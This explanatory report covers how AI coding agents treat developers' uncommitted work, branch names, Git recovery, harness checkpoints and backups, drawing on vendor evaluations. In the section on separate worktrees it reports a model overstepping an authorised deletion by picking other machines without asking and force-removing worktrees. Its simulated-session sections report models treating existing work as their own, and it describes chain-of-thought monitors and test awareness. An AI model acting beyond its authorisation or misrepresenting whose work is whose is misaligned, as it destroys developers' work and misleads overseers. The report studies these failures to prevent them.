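Voria and colleagues didn't compare these projects with similar ones that lacked the instructions, so their study can't show whether writing a rule down helps. They cite an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files written by developers slightly improved success on coding tasks, while files written by language models slightly reduced it. A file can therefore improve compliance without making the agent much better at the task.

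### What reviewers object to

Reviewers often ask for style changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports rates of 23.4% for style revisions and 27.1% for refactoring in agents' pull requests on GitHub, and concludes that general-purpose models don't fully capture local conventions. Some of the refactoring may have been unrelated to conventions.

Reviewers seem less likely to reject a change for style alone. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) classified 353 rejected pull requests by hand. It attributed 35.7% to technical failures, such as failing tests, and 31.2% to workflow reasons, such as duplicates and inactivity. The other 33.1% had no clear cause, often because someone closed them without comment. Style objections may be in that last group or among the technical failures, since a failing automatic check can be a style check. *Where Do AI Coding Agents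 Fail?* (2026), which examined 600 rejected pull requests, found that some agents still did not follow reviewers' explicit instructions after several rounds of feedback.

Reviewers can reject a change just because it is too large. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) describes a pull request that combined so many purposes that the project owner closed it and planned to split the work into smaller pull requests. An agent can look at recent commits to see how large a change its reviewers usually accept.

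Reviewers also point agents to existing code. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, analyzed 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named something in the repository outside the change. One reviewer recommended a function as "the more common pattern". The method misses many such references, so the true share is probably higher. Farrag found no robust difference between agents' and people's pull requests, so these comments aren't good evidence that agents overlook conventions more than people do.

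### What branch names encode

A branch name can contain the type of work, an issue number and a short description, as in `fix/issue-123-login-timeout`. Conventional Branch, a published naming scheme, recommends this form, with prefixes such as `feature/`, `fix/` and `chore/`. *What is a Feature, Really?* (Patkar, Fahmi and colleagues, 2025) found branches named in the style `feature/name` in 6,637 of 53,802 active GitHub repositories, or about 12%. The study didn't count other prefixes, so the share of projects with some naming scheme may be much higher.

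Some projects enforce a format for branch names. HIC's *Git & Commit Conventions*, on a Rwandan health ministry site, describes an automatic check that rejects branches without an approved prefix. Such a check would accept `fix/login-timeout` even if the branch changed only the rounding code.

Many branch names give little evidence of a developer's purpose. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) notes that a popular bot for updating a project's dependencies creates branches whose names begin with `renovate/`. *Choosing the Right Git Workflow* (2025) describes a trunk-based workflow in which a team commits to the main branch several times a day and creates few other branches, so the branch name is the same for nearly every task. An agent may also have chosen the name. *Conventional Branch*, a skill file based on the naming scheme, tells agents how to name the branches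 they create.

Tools can copy branch names into other text. Before a developer writes a commit message, Git can run a team's script that inserts the issue number from the branch name. GitHub can suggest a pull request title based on the branch name, and a coding agent can use the name when it drafts a commit message or pull request title. This saves typing but also spreads mistakes. If the developer fixes a rounding bug on `fix/issue-123-login-timeout`, the commit message may include the login issue's number. An agent that later finds this number in the branch name, the commit and the pull request has only one piece of evidence, because all three instances come from the branch name.

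### How branch names go out of date

Developers usually name a branch before they do the work, so the name may not match the later edits. A fix for a login timeout may turn out to need changes to session storage, and soon most of the edits have little to do with timeouts. Or the developer may move on to a rounding error without switching branches.

An agent can check whether a branch name is out of date by running `git diff --stat main...HEAD`, which lists the files that the branch's commits have changed since it left `main`. If nearly all the changes are in `payments.py` but the name refers to other work, the name is probably out of date. The name is also suspect if the branch's work is already in `main`, since Conventional Branch describes branches as temporary and mainly used until developers merge them.

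Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often branch names match their contents. Patkar and colleagues call branches under-explored and didn't compare names with contents. So the 8 to 1 likelihood ratio given earlier for the branch name is still a guess.

The most closely related studies compare code with pull request descriptions. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines descriptions that don't match the code. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions were consistently close in meaning to their changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described single commits precisely but were worse than people at summarizing several commits together. People and agents usually write descriptions after the work is done, so descriptions probably match the code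 better than branch names do.

### Using a branch name once the task is clear

A branch usually outlasts any one request. On `fix/login-timeout`, a developer may type dozens of requests, from "explain this function" to "fix the failing test", all under the same branch name. The name can help the agent choose between two readings of a request, but the agent can't infer a task from the name alone.

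The branch name is more useful for deciding how to carry out the work. The prefix `fix/` is a reason not to add a feature along the way, and an issue number can lead the agent to a fuller description of the problem. The name is also evidence of which commits belong on the branch. If the developer says they meant the rounding test, the agent should fix it whatever the branch name is, but ask before committing the repair to `fix/login-timeout`. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* lists changes made on the wrong branch among its reasons for rejection.

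## Laboratory evaluations of how agents treat uncommitted and untracked changes

A branch name records what a developer planned to do, while uncommitted and untracked changes show what they have done since the last commit.

`git diff` prints the old and new text of each changed line, so an agent can see how the code is changing. In the running example, `auth.py` by itself shows a timeout of 60 seconds, and the diff shows that somebody raised it from 30. If the same diff adds a `timeout` argument to a function and passes it at two of the function's five call sites, the agent can tell where the developer stopped and what they would probably do next. The list of changed files also shows which parts of the project the work involves.

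The staging area can show what the developer has decided to keep. A developer who has staged a timeout change, but not the debugging message beside it, probably wants only the timeout change in the next commit. Deletions are also evidence of what the developer wants. If the developer has removed an old login function, a test that still calls it will fail, and an agent may mistake the removal for damage and put the function back.

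Uncommitted and untracked changes are also the work a developer can most easily lose. The working tree often holds the only copy, so a single command that restores `auth.py` to its last commit can erase an afternoon's editing.

An agent may run such a command because it assumes the uncommitted changes are its own mistakes. Suppose it has edited eight files, the tests still fail, and it discards every uncommitted change to start again. This would also delete the developer's timeout edit. The agent may also mistake untracked files like `seed.sql` for clutter, since its own scratch scripts and logs are untracked too and look similar in a list.

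Training may encourage both errors. Each run in IDE-Bench starts from a fresh copy of the project, so any uncommitted changes at the end are the agent's own. A model trained on tasks like that could discard every uncommitted change without doing harm, and might do the same in a workspace where some of the changes belong to somebody else.

### Unsaved text in the editor

`git diff` also omits unsaved text, because it compares files on disk. If the developer has corrected the rounding in `payments.py` but not saved it, and the agent then writes its own correction to disk, the two versions of the file will each lack the other's changes.

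The outcome depends on the editor. VS Code normally keeps the unsaved text and warns of a conflict when the developer tries to save. The developer can compare the two versions or overwrite the agent's. If they discard the buffer instead, they lose their correction, and Git has no copy of it.

A developer may also save a file partway through a rollout. An edit they typed before making the request doesn't reach the disk until they save, which may be ten minutes after the agent read the file. If the agent then overwrites the whole file using its earlier copy, it erases the edit. The agent can avoid this by rereading the file just before writing and replacing only the lines it means to change.

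It is safer to find out about unsaved text before starting. An editor extension could list the files with unsaved text for the agent, which could then ask the developer to save them. An agent in a plain terminal has no such list, but it can still ask before editing a file the developer probably has open.

### Training with a simulated user

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes training meant to protect edits that arrive during a rollout. Such edits made Codex models more likely to attempt destructive actions, but the addendum gives no rates, so the size of the effect is unknown.

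OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behavior and so makes that behavior more common. The training worked roughly as follows:

1. The model began a coding task.
2. A "user model", which played the part of the developer, made edits that conflicted with the model's work.
3. The model continued with the task.
4. If the model did not revert the user's edits during the rollout, it received a reward.

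For example, if the simulated user changed the login timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the model would earn the reward by leaving it at 60.

This reward alone doesn't teach the model to handle the conflict well. A model could leave the 60 unchanged and still write a fix that works only with 30, or stop without finishing. OpenAI doesn't describe how it balanced this reward against rewards for completing the task. The simulated user may also have been tidier than a real one, as the simulated developers in Li and colleagues' study were.

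### Scores for avoiding destructive actions

OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions, and tested seven models with it. The later scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Destructive action avoidance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
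| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 |

The share of failures fell from about a third to a tenth, but the table is weak evidence that training with the simulated user caused the improvement. GPT-5.2-Codex, which had that training, scored only 0.01 above GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI doesn't say in the addendum whether the earlier model also had it, and the two models probably differ in other ways.

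The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI also trained this model with a simulated user, but some of the gain may come from an instruction about conflicting edits that OpenAI added to the Codex CLI prompt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) supports this reading because it says earlier evaluations used extra prompting to keep models from overwriting users' work. A developer who runs one of these models in a harness without that prompting may get less careful behavior than the scores suggest.

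OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the tests and scored its own models. It has not published the tasks or how many there are. If there were 100, the gap between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Thinking would be two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. OpenAI calls the two models roughly equal.

The scores also don't measure how often agents destroy work in ordinary use. OpenAI describes the user's changes in this test as "adversarially injected", meaning that the testers placed them where an agent was likely to overwrite them. GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, but it probably destroys something in far fewer than a tenth of ordinary tasks, partly because many rollouts never come near a developer's unfinished edits.

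The scores also can't rank OpenAI's models against other companies' models, because OpenAI tested only its own. Anthropic's advice to builders about unfamiliar files suggests that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Benchmarks that start from a fresh copy of a project can't compare the companies' models on this problem either, because they contain no uncommitted work for an agent to lose.

### Undoing only the agent's own work

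Undoing its own work is a harder test for the agent. Suppose the agent has worked on the login problem for an hour while the developer edited the same project, and the developer then types "revert your changes". The agent must remove all of its own edits and none of the developer's.

OpenAI introduced a test of this kind with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It noted that destructive actions can be especially common when an agent has to revert or clean up files in a workspace that users or other agents are still changing. OpenAI trained its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting "implicit, simulated user work". "Implicit" presumably means that nobody told the agent which changes were the user's.

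| Model | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex has one of the best scores on the avoidance test and the worst on both measures of the reversion test. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but a model can do well on the avoidance test by never reverting anything, while on the reversion test it has to revert something and so has to identify which changes are its own.

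GPT-5.3-Codex more likely removed too much than too little, for instance by restoring whole files to their last commit, which erases the user's edits along with the agent's. Too much caution can't explain its score of only 0.08 for preserving the user's work, because refusing to revert anything would have preserved nearly all of it.

The prompt may have contributed. OpenAI's starter prompt for Codex allows `git reset --hard` when the user requests it, and a model could read "revert your changes" as such a request, even though the developer asked it to undo only its own changes. OpenAI does not describe training models to revert changes selectively before GPT-5.4 Thinking, so GPT-5.3-Codex may have learned to leave the developer's edits alone without learning to separate them from its own.

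GPT-5.3-Codex may not be worse than GPT-5.2-Codex at perfect reversion. If each run either passes or fails, a rounded score of 0.01 requires at least 67 runs. With 67 runs, the scores would mean one success for GPT-5.3-Codex and six for GPT-5.2-Codex, a gap small enough that it could be due to chance.

The two newer models improved in different ways. OpenAI doesn't define its measures, but perfect reversion presumably requires both preserving the user's work and removing the agent's. If so, among the cases where each model preserved the user's work, GPT-5.4 Thinking fully removed its own changes in about a third, and GPT-5.5 in about nine-tenths. GPT-5.5 was hardly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at preserving the user's work, and failed to do so in 43% of cases.

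Long rollouts make perfect reversion difficult because small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent has to decide who made each of 20 changes and is right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. To match GPT-5.5's score of 0.52, it would have to be right about 97% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many changes its tasks involve, so the accuracy per change could be higher or lower.

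A request like "undo what you did" is therefore risky when a developer has been working alongside the agent. Asking the agent to list its changes first is safer, because the developer can spot their own edits in the list before they are lost.

### Scores for GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models (Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna) to avoid overwriting users' work without relying on the extra prompting. It also added a measure that counts a run as a success only if the model completes the task without overwriting protected data.

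| Model | Avoidance only | Avoidance and a correct result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The old measure, avoidance, was incomplete because an agent that did nothing would score 1.00 on it. The same agent would score zero on the new combined measure. GPT-5.5 left the user's work alone in 88% of runs, but in half of those it failed to finish the task correctly. A developer wants an agent to leave existing work alone and finish the task correctly, and no model did both in even half of its runs on these difficult tasks.

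OpenAI calls Sol's avoidance score slightly below GPT-5.5's, but Sol's failure rate is about 40% higher (17% against 12%). The scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 still had the extra prompting when it scored 0.88. If it did, Sol came fairly close without that help, but if not, Sol is less careful than its predecessor. OpenAI reports no selective reversion scores alongside these, so no published result shows whether Sol kept the gains made from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

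OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT in August, but Codex kept using the July versions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), so the scores above remained the relevant ones for coding.

The avoidance test also doesn't cover every way an agent can lose files. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI acknowledged a handful of deletions caused by a mishandled directory setting, an error unrelated to who had made which changes.

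### Results for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives no avoidance or reversion score in its safety and alignment sections or in its appendix on the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The nearest result comes from tests in workplace software such as email, messaging and project management, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking items made mistakes easy. GPT-5.6 Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of these tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rate was 0.0% for Astra and all three GPT-5.6 models. This encouraging result fits the idea that prompting explains part of the earlier scores. But an agent that takes care not to delete the wrong email may still fail to recognize an uncommitted edit as the developer's.

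OpenAI did keep a version of the coding test to check whether a second model, called a monitor, can detect when an agent has mishandled protected changes in the workspace. In one setup, the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but can't see its actions. This monitor was much better at catching GPT-5.6 Sol than GPT-5.5, because Sol wrote more explicitly about the deletions and reversions it planned. OpenAI notes that this explicitness makes the behavior easier to detect but doesn't necessarily mean it happens more often.

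The same kind of monitor did worse with GPT-6 Astra, even when OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length. OpenAI leaves out results with fewer than three cases of the behavior being tested but discusses Astra's results on this test, so Astra apparently still mishandled users' changes in at least a few runs. A harness that protects a developer's work should therefore check the commands an agent is about to run rather than rely on the agent's reasoning to reveal a planned deletion.

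### Simulated sessions from inside OpenAI

OpenAI has also studied sessions closer to ordinary use. For GPT-5.5, it took coding sessions from its own staff, stopped each one before the final turn and had two models continue it. A simulator with access to the state of the code supplied the results of tool calls that depended on outside systems. A monitor then looked for misbehavior and rated its severity from 0 to 4. Another model, asked to pick out the real session from each pair, chose correctly only 52.5% of the time, so the simulation was fairly realistic.

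OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more than GPT-5.4 Thinking, although nearly all of the misbehavior was minor. One of the kinds that increased by a statistically significant amount was acting as though existing work was the model's own, which is surprising because GPT-5.5 had the best reversion scores. This may be because the reversion test resembles a situation OpenAI trained for, in which the agent has to work out who made which changes, while an ordinary request gives it less reason to consider the question. The category may also include taking credit for existing work, which doesn't destroy anything. OpenAI gives no rate for this category.

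In similar simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI attributes misbehavior in coding partly to a tendency to treat an action as allowed unless it is explicitly and unambiguously prohibited. That tendency is especially dangerous for uncommitted and untracked work. `seed.sql` contains no instruction against deleting it, and a developer who never expected the agent to touch the file would have no reason to give one.

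OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 tasks, and the monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of them, or about 1 in 1,600. It flagged GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times on the same tasks. On a slightly smaller set, it flagged GPT-6 Sol 42 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 66 times. These counts cover every kind of serious misbehavior, including misuse of passwords, and OpenAI doesn't report lost edits separately.

Astra's chain of thought also showed signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The simulations are better evidence of ordinary behavior than the adversarial tests are. But OpenAI's staff may work differently from other developers, and the company warns against treating the results as rates for outside users.

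### Telling whose change is whose

An agent needs a record besides Git to separate its own changes from the developer's. The most direct is a log in which the harness records the file, the old text and the new text for every edit the agent makes. To undo an edit, the agent puts the old text back.

Such a log misses changes that the agent causes indirectly by running a formatter or a command that regenerates a file, because those changes don't pass through its editing tool. The model can also lose track of its edits in a long rollout, because many harnesses replace the early part of a conversation with a summary to save space. The harness should therefore keep the log in a file that the model can reread.

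A status check before the first edit lists what the developer had already changed. The agent also needs the diffs and copies of the untracked files, because a file the developer had already modified, such as `auth.py`, is listed as modified both before and after the agent edits it. By default, `git status` lists a wholly untracked folder only by name, so the list doesn't change if the agent later adds a file there. Even a complete starting record leaves out unsaved text and anything the developer changes during the rollout.

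The log and the starting record are most useful together. Suppose `auth.py` differs from the last commit in four places at the end of a rollout.

| Change in `auth.py` | In the starting record | In the agent's log | Who probably made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout raised from 30 to 60 | Yes | No | The developer, before the request |
| New helper function | No | Yes | The agent |
| Reworded log message | No | No | The developer or another program, during the rollout |
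| Spacing changed throughout | No | No, but the agent ran a formatter | Unclear |

If the developer asks the agent to undo its work, the agent should remove the helper function and keep the new timeout and the reworded log message. It should ask about the spacing, since the developer's editor may also have reformatted the file. Another agent working in the same folder could have reworded the message, but the first agent should still keep the change because it has no reason to think the change is its own.

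The agent and the developer sometimes edit the same line. If the agent changes a timeout from 30 to 45 and the developer then changes it to 60, restoring 30 would undo the developer's decision along with the agent's. The agent can detect this by comparing its log with the file, which no longer contains the text the agent wrote. It should then leave the line alone and mention it to the developer.

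When an agent isn't sure whether it made a change, leaving the change in place is usually right. Suppose the developer needs 2 minutes to remove an edit the agent left behind, but 30 minutes to redo one of their own that the agent removed. By Horvitz's formula, the agent should remove the change without asking only if it is at least 30 / (30 + 2), or about 94%, sure that the change is its own. An agent that followed this rule would sometimes leave its own edits behind and list them for the developer. It would presumably fail OpenAI's test of perfect reversion in those cases, but the developer would lose very little.

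A separate worktree avoids most of these problems while the agent is working, because the developer normally doesn't edit files there. But the worktree lacks the developer's unfinished edits, and the agent's changes eventually have to be merged into the developer's working copy. If the developer and the agent have edited the same lines of `auth.py`, someone must combine the two versions. Git blocks a merge that would overwrite uncommitted changes. An agent that discarded those changes to complete the merge would cause the loss that the worktree was supposed to prevent.

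Worktrees of the same repository share one list of stashes, so an agent that runs `git stash pop` in its own worktree may apply the developer's stash there by mistake. If the worktrees also use the same local database, a test that clears it from one worktree affects the other.

In one session inside OpenAI, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When the model couldn't find machines with those names, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and removed worktrees by force. OpenAI reports that the model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines might have been lost. Git refuses to remove a worktree that contains modified or untracked files unless the force option is used. An agent that meets this refusal knows that the worktree contains uncommitted work, and should find out whose it is before going further.

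## What version control, checkpoints and backups can restore

Git can restore a version of a file only if somebody has committed, staged or stashed that version. Saving a file in the editor does not give Git a copy. Several Git commands also overwrite uncommitted work without a warning, unlike the command that removes a worktree. A file in a Git project is therefore not always recoverable, where "recoverable" means that the developer could restore it by a known route and with a known amount of effort.

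### What each Git command destroys

When a developer stages a file, Git stores its content as an object in the project's hidden `.git` folder. Commits and stashes are also objects, and they refer to the stored files. An object usually stays on disk for a while after the last reference to it disappears, so the developer can recover some kinds of lost work.

In the table, "unaffected" means the command leaves the data alone, and "no copy" means Git keeps nothing to restore. The other entries show where to look.

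| Action | Committed | Staged | Unstaged | Untracked | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git restore <file>` | Unaffected | Unaffected | No copy | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `git reset --hard` | Unaffected | `git fsck` | No copy | Usually unaffected | Usually unaffected |
| `git reset --hard <older commit>` | Reflog | `git fsck` | No copy | Usually unaffected | Usually unaffected |
| `git clean -fd` | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | No copy | Unaffected |
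| `git clean -fdx` | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | No copy | No copy |
| `git stash`, then `git stash drop` | Unaffected | `git fsck` | `git fsck` | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `git branch -D <branch>` | Reflog of `HEAD`, if the developer worked on the branch here | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| `git push --force` | Another clone that has the old commits | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

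In the running example, a hard reset destroys the unstaged edits to `auth.py` but leaves the untracked `seed.sql` in place. `git clean -f` deletes `seed.sql` but keeps the edits, because it removes only untracked files. An agent that runs both commands to get a clean copy of the project destroys both the edits and the file, and Git can't restore either.

These results differ if the developer has staged a change. By default, `git restore` copies a file from the staging area, according to its manual. Suppose the developer changed the login timeout from 30 seconds to 45, staged that change, and then tried 60 without staging it. `git restore auth.py` brings back 45 and destroys 60. A hard reset brings back 30 and also destroys 60, but leaves the version with 45 as an object that nothing refers to. `git fsck --unreachable` lists such objects without file names, so the developer may have to open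 many of them to find the right one.

A hard reset normally spares the untracked `seed.sql`, but it could delete or overwrite the file if the commit that the agent resets to contains its own `seed.sql`. According to an older version of Git's manual for `git reset`, the command deletes untracked files that are in the way of tracked ones. The newer version warns that it may overwrite untracked files.

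The other exception is when the developer has run `git add seed.sql` but not committed the file. Worley and Hamano (2014) discuss this case on Git's mailing list in *Git reset --hard with staged changes*. Worley concludes from Git's behavior that a file counts as tracked if it is in the last commit or the staging area. A hard reset would then remove `seed.sql`, because it removes tracked files that the commit doesn't contain. But staging the file stored a copy in Git, so `git fsck` could find the content.

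Git's manual suggests using the `-x` option of `git clean` to remove build products, but the option would also delete an ignored local database or password file, which the developer may not be able to recreate.

A stash is safer than any of these commands if the agent only needs a clean working tree for a while. According to Git's manual for `git stash`, a plain stash leaves untracked and ignored files in place. Adding `-u` also saves and removes untracked files, and `-a` includes ignored ones as well. `git stash pop` brings the work back, but unless the agent adds `--index`, it usually returns staged edits as unstaged ones, which can lose the developer's record of what they meant to commit.

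If someone drops a stash by mistake, the normal safety mechanisms can't recover it, but Git's manual includes a search for commits that are still in the repository but that nothing refers to. The search looks for the text "WIP", which Git puts in a stash's label by default. A developer who had labeled the stash "half-finished timeout fix" would need to search without that filter.

### The reflog and when Git deletes old objects

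The reflog is a local record of the commits that `HEAD` (the developer's current position in the history) and each branch have pointed to. If an agent runs `git reset --hard HEAD~3`, which moves the branch back three commits, the reflog still contains the branch's old position. The developer can create a new branch there and get all three commits back. The reflog doesn't record uncommitted edits, so it can't restore the 60-second timeout.

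`git reset` also saves the branch's old position as `ORIG_HEAD`, until a later reset or merge overwrites it. `git reset --hard ORIG_HEAD` would return to the old commit but, according to Git's manual, discard any edits made since. `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD` recovers the commits without changing any files.

Git doesn't keep these records forever. Git's documentation of its cleanup settings gives these defaults:

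| Item | Git may remove it after |
|---|---|
| Reflog entry for a commit that the branch still includes | 90 days |
| Reflog entry for a commit that the branch no longer includes | 30 days |
| Object that nothing refers to | 2 weeks |

These are minimum ages, and Git deletes nothing until a cleanup runs. Some commands start a cleanup automatically once the repository has about 6,700 loose objects or more than 50 packs (files that hold many objects together), so old objects may survive for months in a quiet project and for a much shorter time in a busy one. The developer can also change the limits. Setting `gc.pruneExpire` to "now" lets a cleanup delete unreferenced objects regardless of age.

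According to an older copy of Git's manual, a cleanup keeps objects that the staging area, a remote-tracking branch or the reflog still refers to. If an agent drops three commits on June 1, their reflog entry should protect them until about July 1. The first cleanup in July could then remove both the entry and the commits, because the two-week limit for unreferenced objects is based on an object's age, not on how long it has been unreferenced. For the same reason, a version of `auth.py` that the developer staged three weeks ago could disappear soon after a hard reset.

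Deleting a branch also deletes its reflog. According to Git's manual, `git branch -d` deletes a branch only if the developer has merged it, while `-D` deletes it either way. The commits may still appear in the reflog of `HEAD` if the developer worked on that branch in the same worktree. Git also prints the ID of the branch's last commit when it deletes the branch, so an agent should keep that output.

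A forced push is harder to reverse, because the loss happens on the remote. Suppose a colleague has pushed two commits that the developer hasn't fetched, and the agent force-pushes the developer's version of the branch. The developer's clone can't restore the colleague's commits. The server may have no reflog to recover them from, because Git by default usually keeps reflogs only in repositories with a working tree, which a server's copy often lacks. The colleague's laptop may be the only certain source. `git push --force-with-lease` reduces the risk because it fails if the remote branch has moved since the local clone last recorded its position.

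Other copies may exist outside Git. If `auth.py` is still open in the editor, the undo history may contain the 60-second timeout. If the agent ran `git diff` before the reset, the session transcript contains the changed lines, which someone could retype. Neither source is reliable. For example, Google's *Manage sessions and history* describes a Gemini CLI option that deletes a session's conversation history and tool output on exit.

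### How checkpoints work

A checkpoint can restore some work that Git can't, because the harness copies files even if the developer hasn't staged or committed them. Harnesses differ in how much they copy.

| Harness | What it copies | When | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files that its editing tools change | Before an edit, with one checkpoint per prompt | Snapshot files belonging to the session |
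| Gemini CLI | All project files | Before an approved file-changing tool runs | A shadow Git repository |
| Cline | Project files | After each tool call | A shadow Git repository |
| Cursor | Files that its agent changes | Before significant changes by the agent | Local storage outside the project's Git repository |

Claude Code's checkpoints depend on its editing tools. Each prompt starts a checkpoint, and the developer can use `/rewind` to restore the files, the conversation or both. Anthropic says Claude Code keeps snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Once the snapshots are deleted, a rewind can fail with a message that it restored no files.

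Gemini CLI can save snapshots of a project's files in a shadow repository, a second Git repository that leaves the project's own history unchanged. The feature is off by default. According to a guide hosted by Mintlify, Gemini CLI takes a snapshot when the developer approves a tool that modifies files, such as `write_file`. Restoring a snapshot reverts every file in the project, restores the conversation and proposes the original tool call again, according to Google's *Checkpointing*.

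Tabnine's command-line coding agent uses the same design. Kiro's *Checkpointing* describes another shadow repository, whose snapshots belong to a single chat session. In both tools, the developer has to turn the feature on.

These designs fail in different ways. Suppose the developer saves a correction in `payments.py` after a snapshot and then asks to undo the agent's work on `auth.py`. Gemini CLI would revert both files, because it restores the whole project. Claude Code would leave `payments.py` alone if its agent had not edited that file. But if a shell command had damaged `payments.py`, Gemini CLI could restore it from the snapshot, and Claude Code probably could not.

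### Changes that checkpoints miss

The most important gap in Claude Code's checkpoints is that they generally don't cover changes made by shell commands, since an agent normally runs `git reset`, `git clean` and `rm` that way. According to *file checkpointing*, Anthropic's guide for people who use Claude Code's system in their own programs, a rewind can still undo a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation.

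The order of the agent's actions can therefore determine whether the developer gets their work back. Suppose the agent adds a line to `auth.py` with its editing tool and then runs a hard reset. The checkpoint's copy from before the agent's edit contains the developer's 60-second timeout, so a rewind can restore it. If the agent runs the reset first, the checkpoint has no copy of the timeout. It also has no copy of `seed.sql` if the agent deletes that file with `git clean` and no editing tool has touched it.

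Claude Code's checkpoints usually don't capture edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. Anthropic recommends using Git to revert those edits. In the running example, `git restore auth.py` would remove both the subagent's changes and the developer's uncommitted ones, so this advice works well only if the developer committed or staged their own work before the subagent edited the file.

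Claude Code also doesn't normally record changes that the developer makes outside it, or edits from other sessions running at the same time. Rewinds skip symbolic and hard links, which let one file appear at more than one path. Anthropic mentions settings files that some developers link into their projects and library files that the package manager pnpm links into place. Claude Code reports how many files it skipped, so the agent should read that message before telling the developer that everything has been restored. In the system for builders, versions before 2.1.216 wrote and deleted through such links, so a rewind could have changed a file outside the project.

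A shadow repository omits ignored files, such as a local database, if it follows the project's ignore rules. Its snapshots also stay on the developer's machine, so a failed disk could destroy them along with the project.

None of these mechanisms copies a database server or a remote system. If the agent runs `seed.sql`, and its first line empties the table of user accounts before adding test data, restoring the file doesn't bring back the accounts. Reverting a deployment file doesn't shut down the server the agent started with it, and restoring the conversation may make matters worse, because the model then has no record of starting the server.

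### What an agent must establish about a backup

Before an agent relies on a backup, it has to confirm that the backup exists, is recent enough, covers the data at risk, can't be affected by the action, and can be restored successfully. Some of these points are easier to confirm by reading than others.

| Condition | What the agent can read | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The backup exists | The backup itself, or a list of commits, stashes or snapshots | Whether the file is complete |
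| It is recent | Its date and the date of the data's last change | Whether it copied the latest data |
| It covers the data | Its contents or list of files | What an encrypted or remote backup contains |
| The action can't reach it | Its location and the account that controls it | Permissions the agent can't inspect |
| Someone has restored it | A record of an earlier test | Whether this particular copy works |

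An agent should check for the snapshot itself, because a setting is not enough to show that a backup exists. If checkpoints are turned on but Git isn't installed, Tabnine's agent creates no snapshots and gives no error.

A nightly backup made at 2 a.m. is only ten hours old at noon, but it lacks everything the developer wrote that morning. The agent should therefore compare the backup's date with the time of the file's last change. Even a backup made after that change can contain old data if the program that made it was reading from an out-of-date copy.

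The agent can check exactly whether Git has a single file's current content. `git hash-object seed.sql` calculates the ID Git would give that content, and `git cat-file -e <ID>` tests whether Git already has an object with that ID. Neither command changes the file or stores a copy. If the object is missing, none of the project's thousands of commits can restore the current content of `seed.sql`. If it is present, the agent still has to check that something refers to it, because otherwise the next cleanup might delete it.

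Whether an action can delete the backup depends on the command. An ignored folder called `backups/` survives `git clean -fd` but not `git clean -fdx`. The reflog survives both, but deleting the whole project folder removes it because it is inside `.git`. These commands can't delete a remote backup, but an agent with a password that permits deletion could. The agent may not be able to tell what a password permits without trying it, and trying it could delete the backup.

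The agent can sometimes test a restore almost entirely by reading. For a text file in Git, it can print the stored version with `git show` and compare it with the file on disk. A database backup needs a trial restore, such as loading it into an empty database and comparing row counts. This takes time and disk space, and the agent needs permission to create the extra database. It must also be certain it isn't loading the backup over the original.

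Small doubts about each condition add up. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of each of the five, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that all five hold is then only 77%. If a restore takes 10 minutes and a failed one loses the developer four hours of work, the expected loss is about 62 minutes, nearly twice the 33 minutes for the backup that works nine times in ten. The agent would need to be about 98% sure of each condition for a 90% chance that all five hold.

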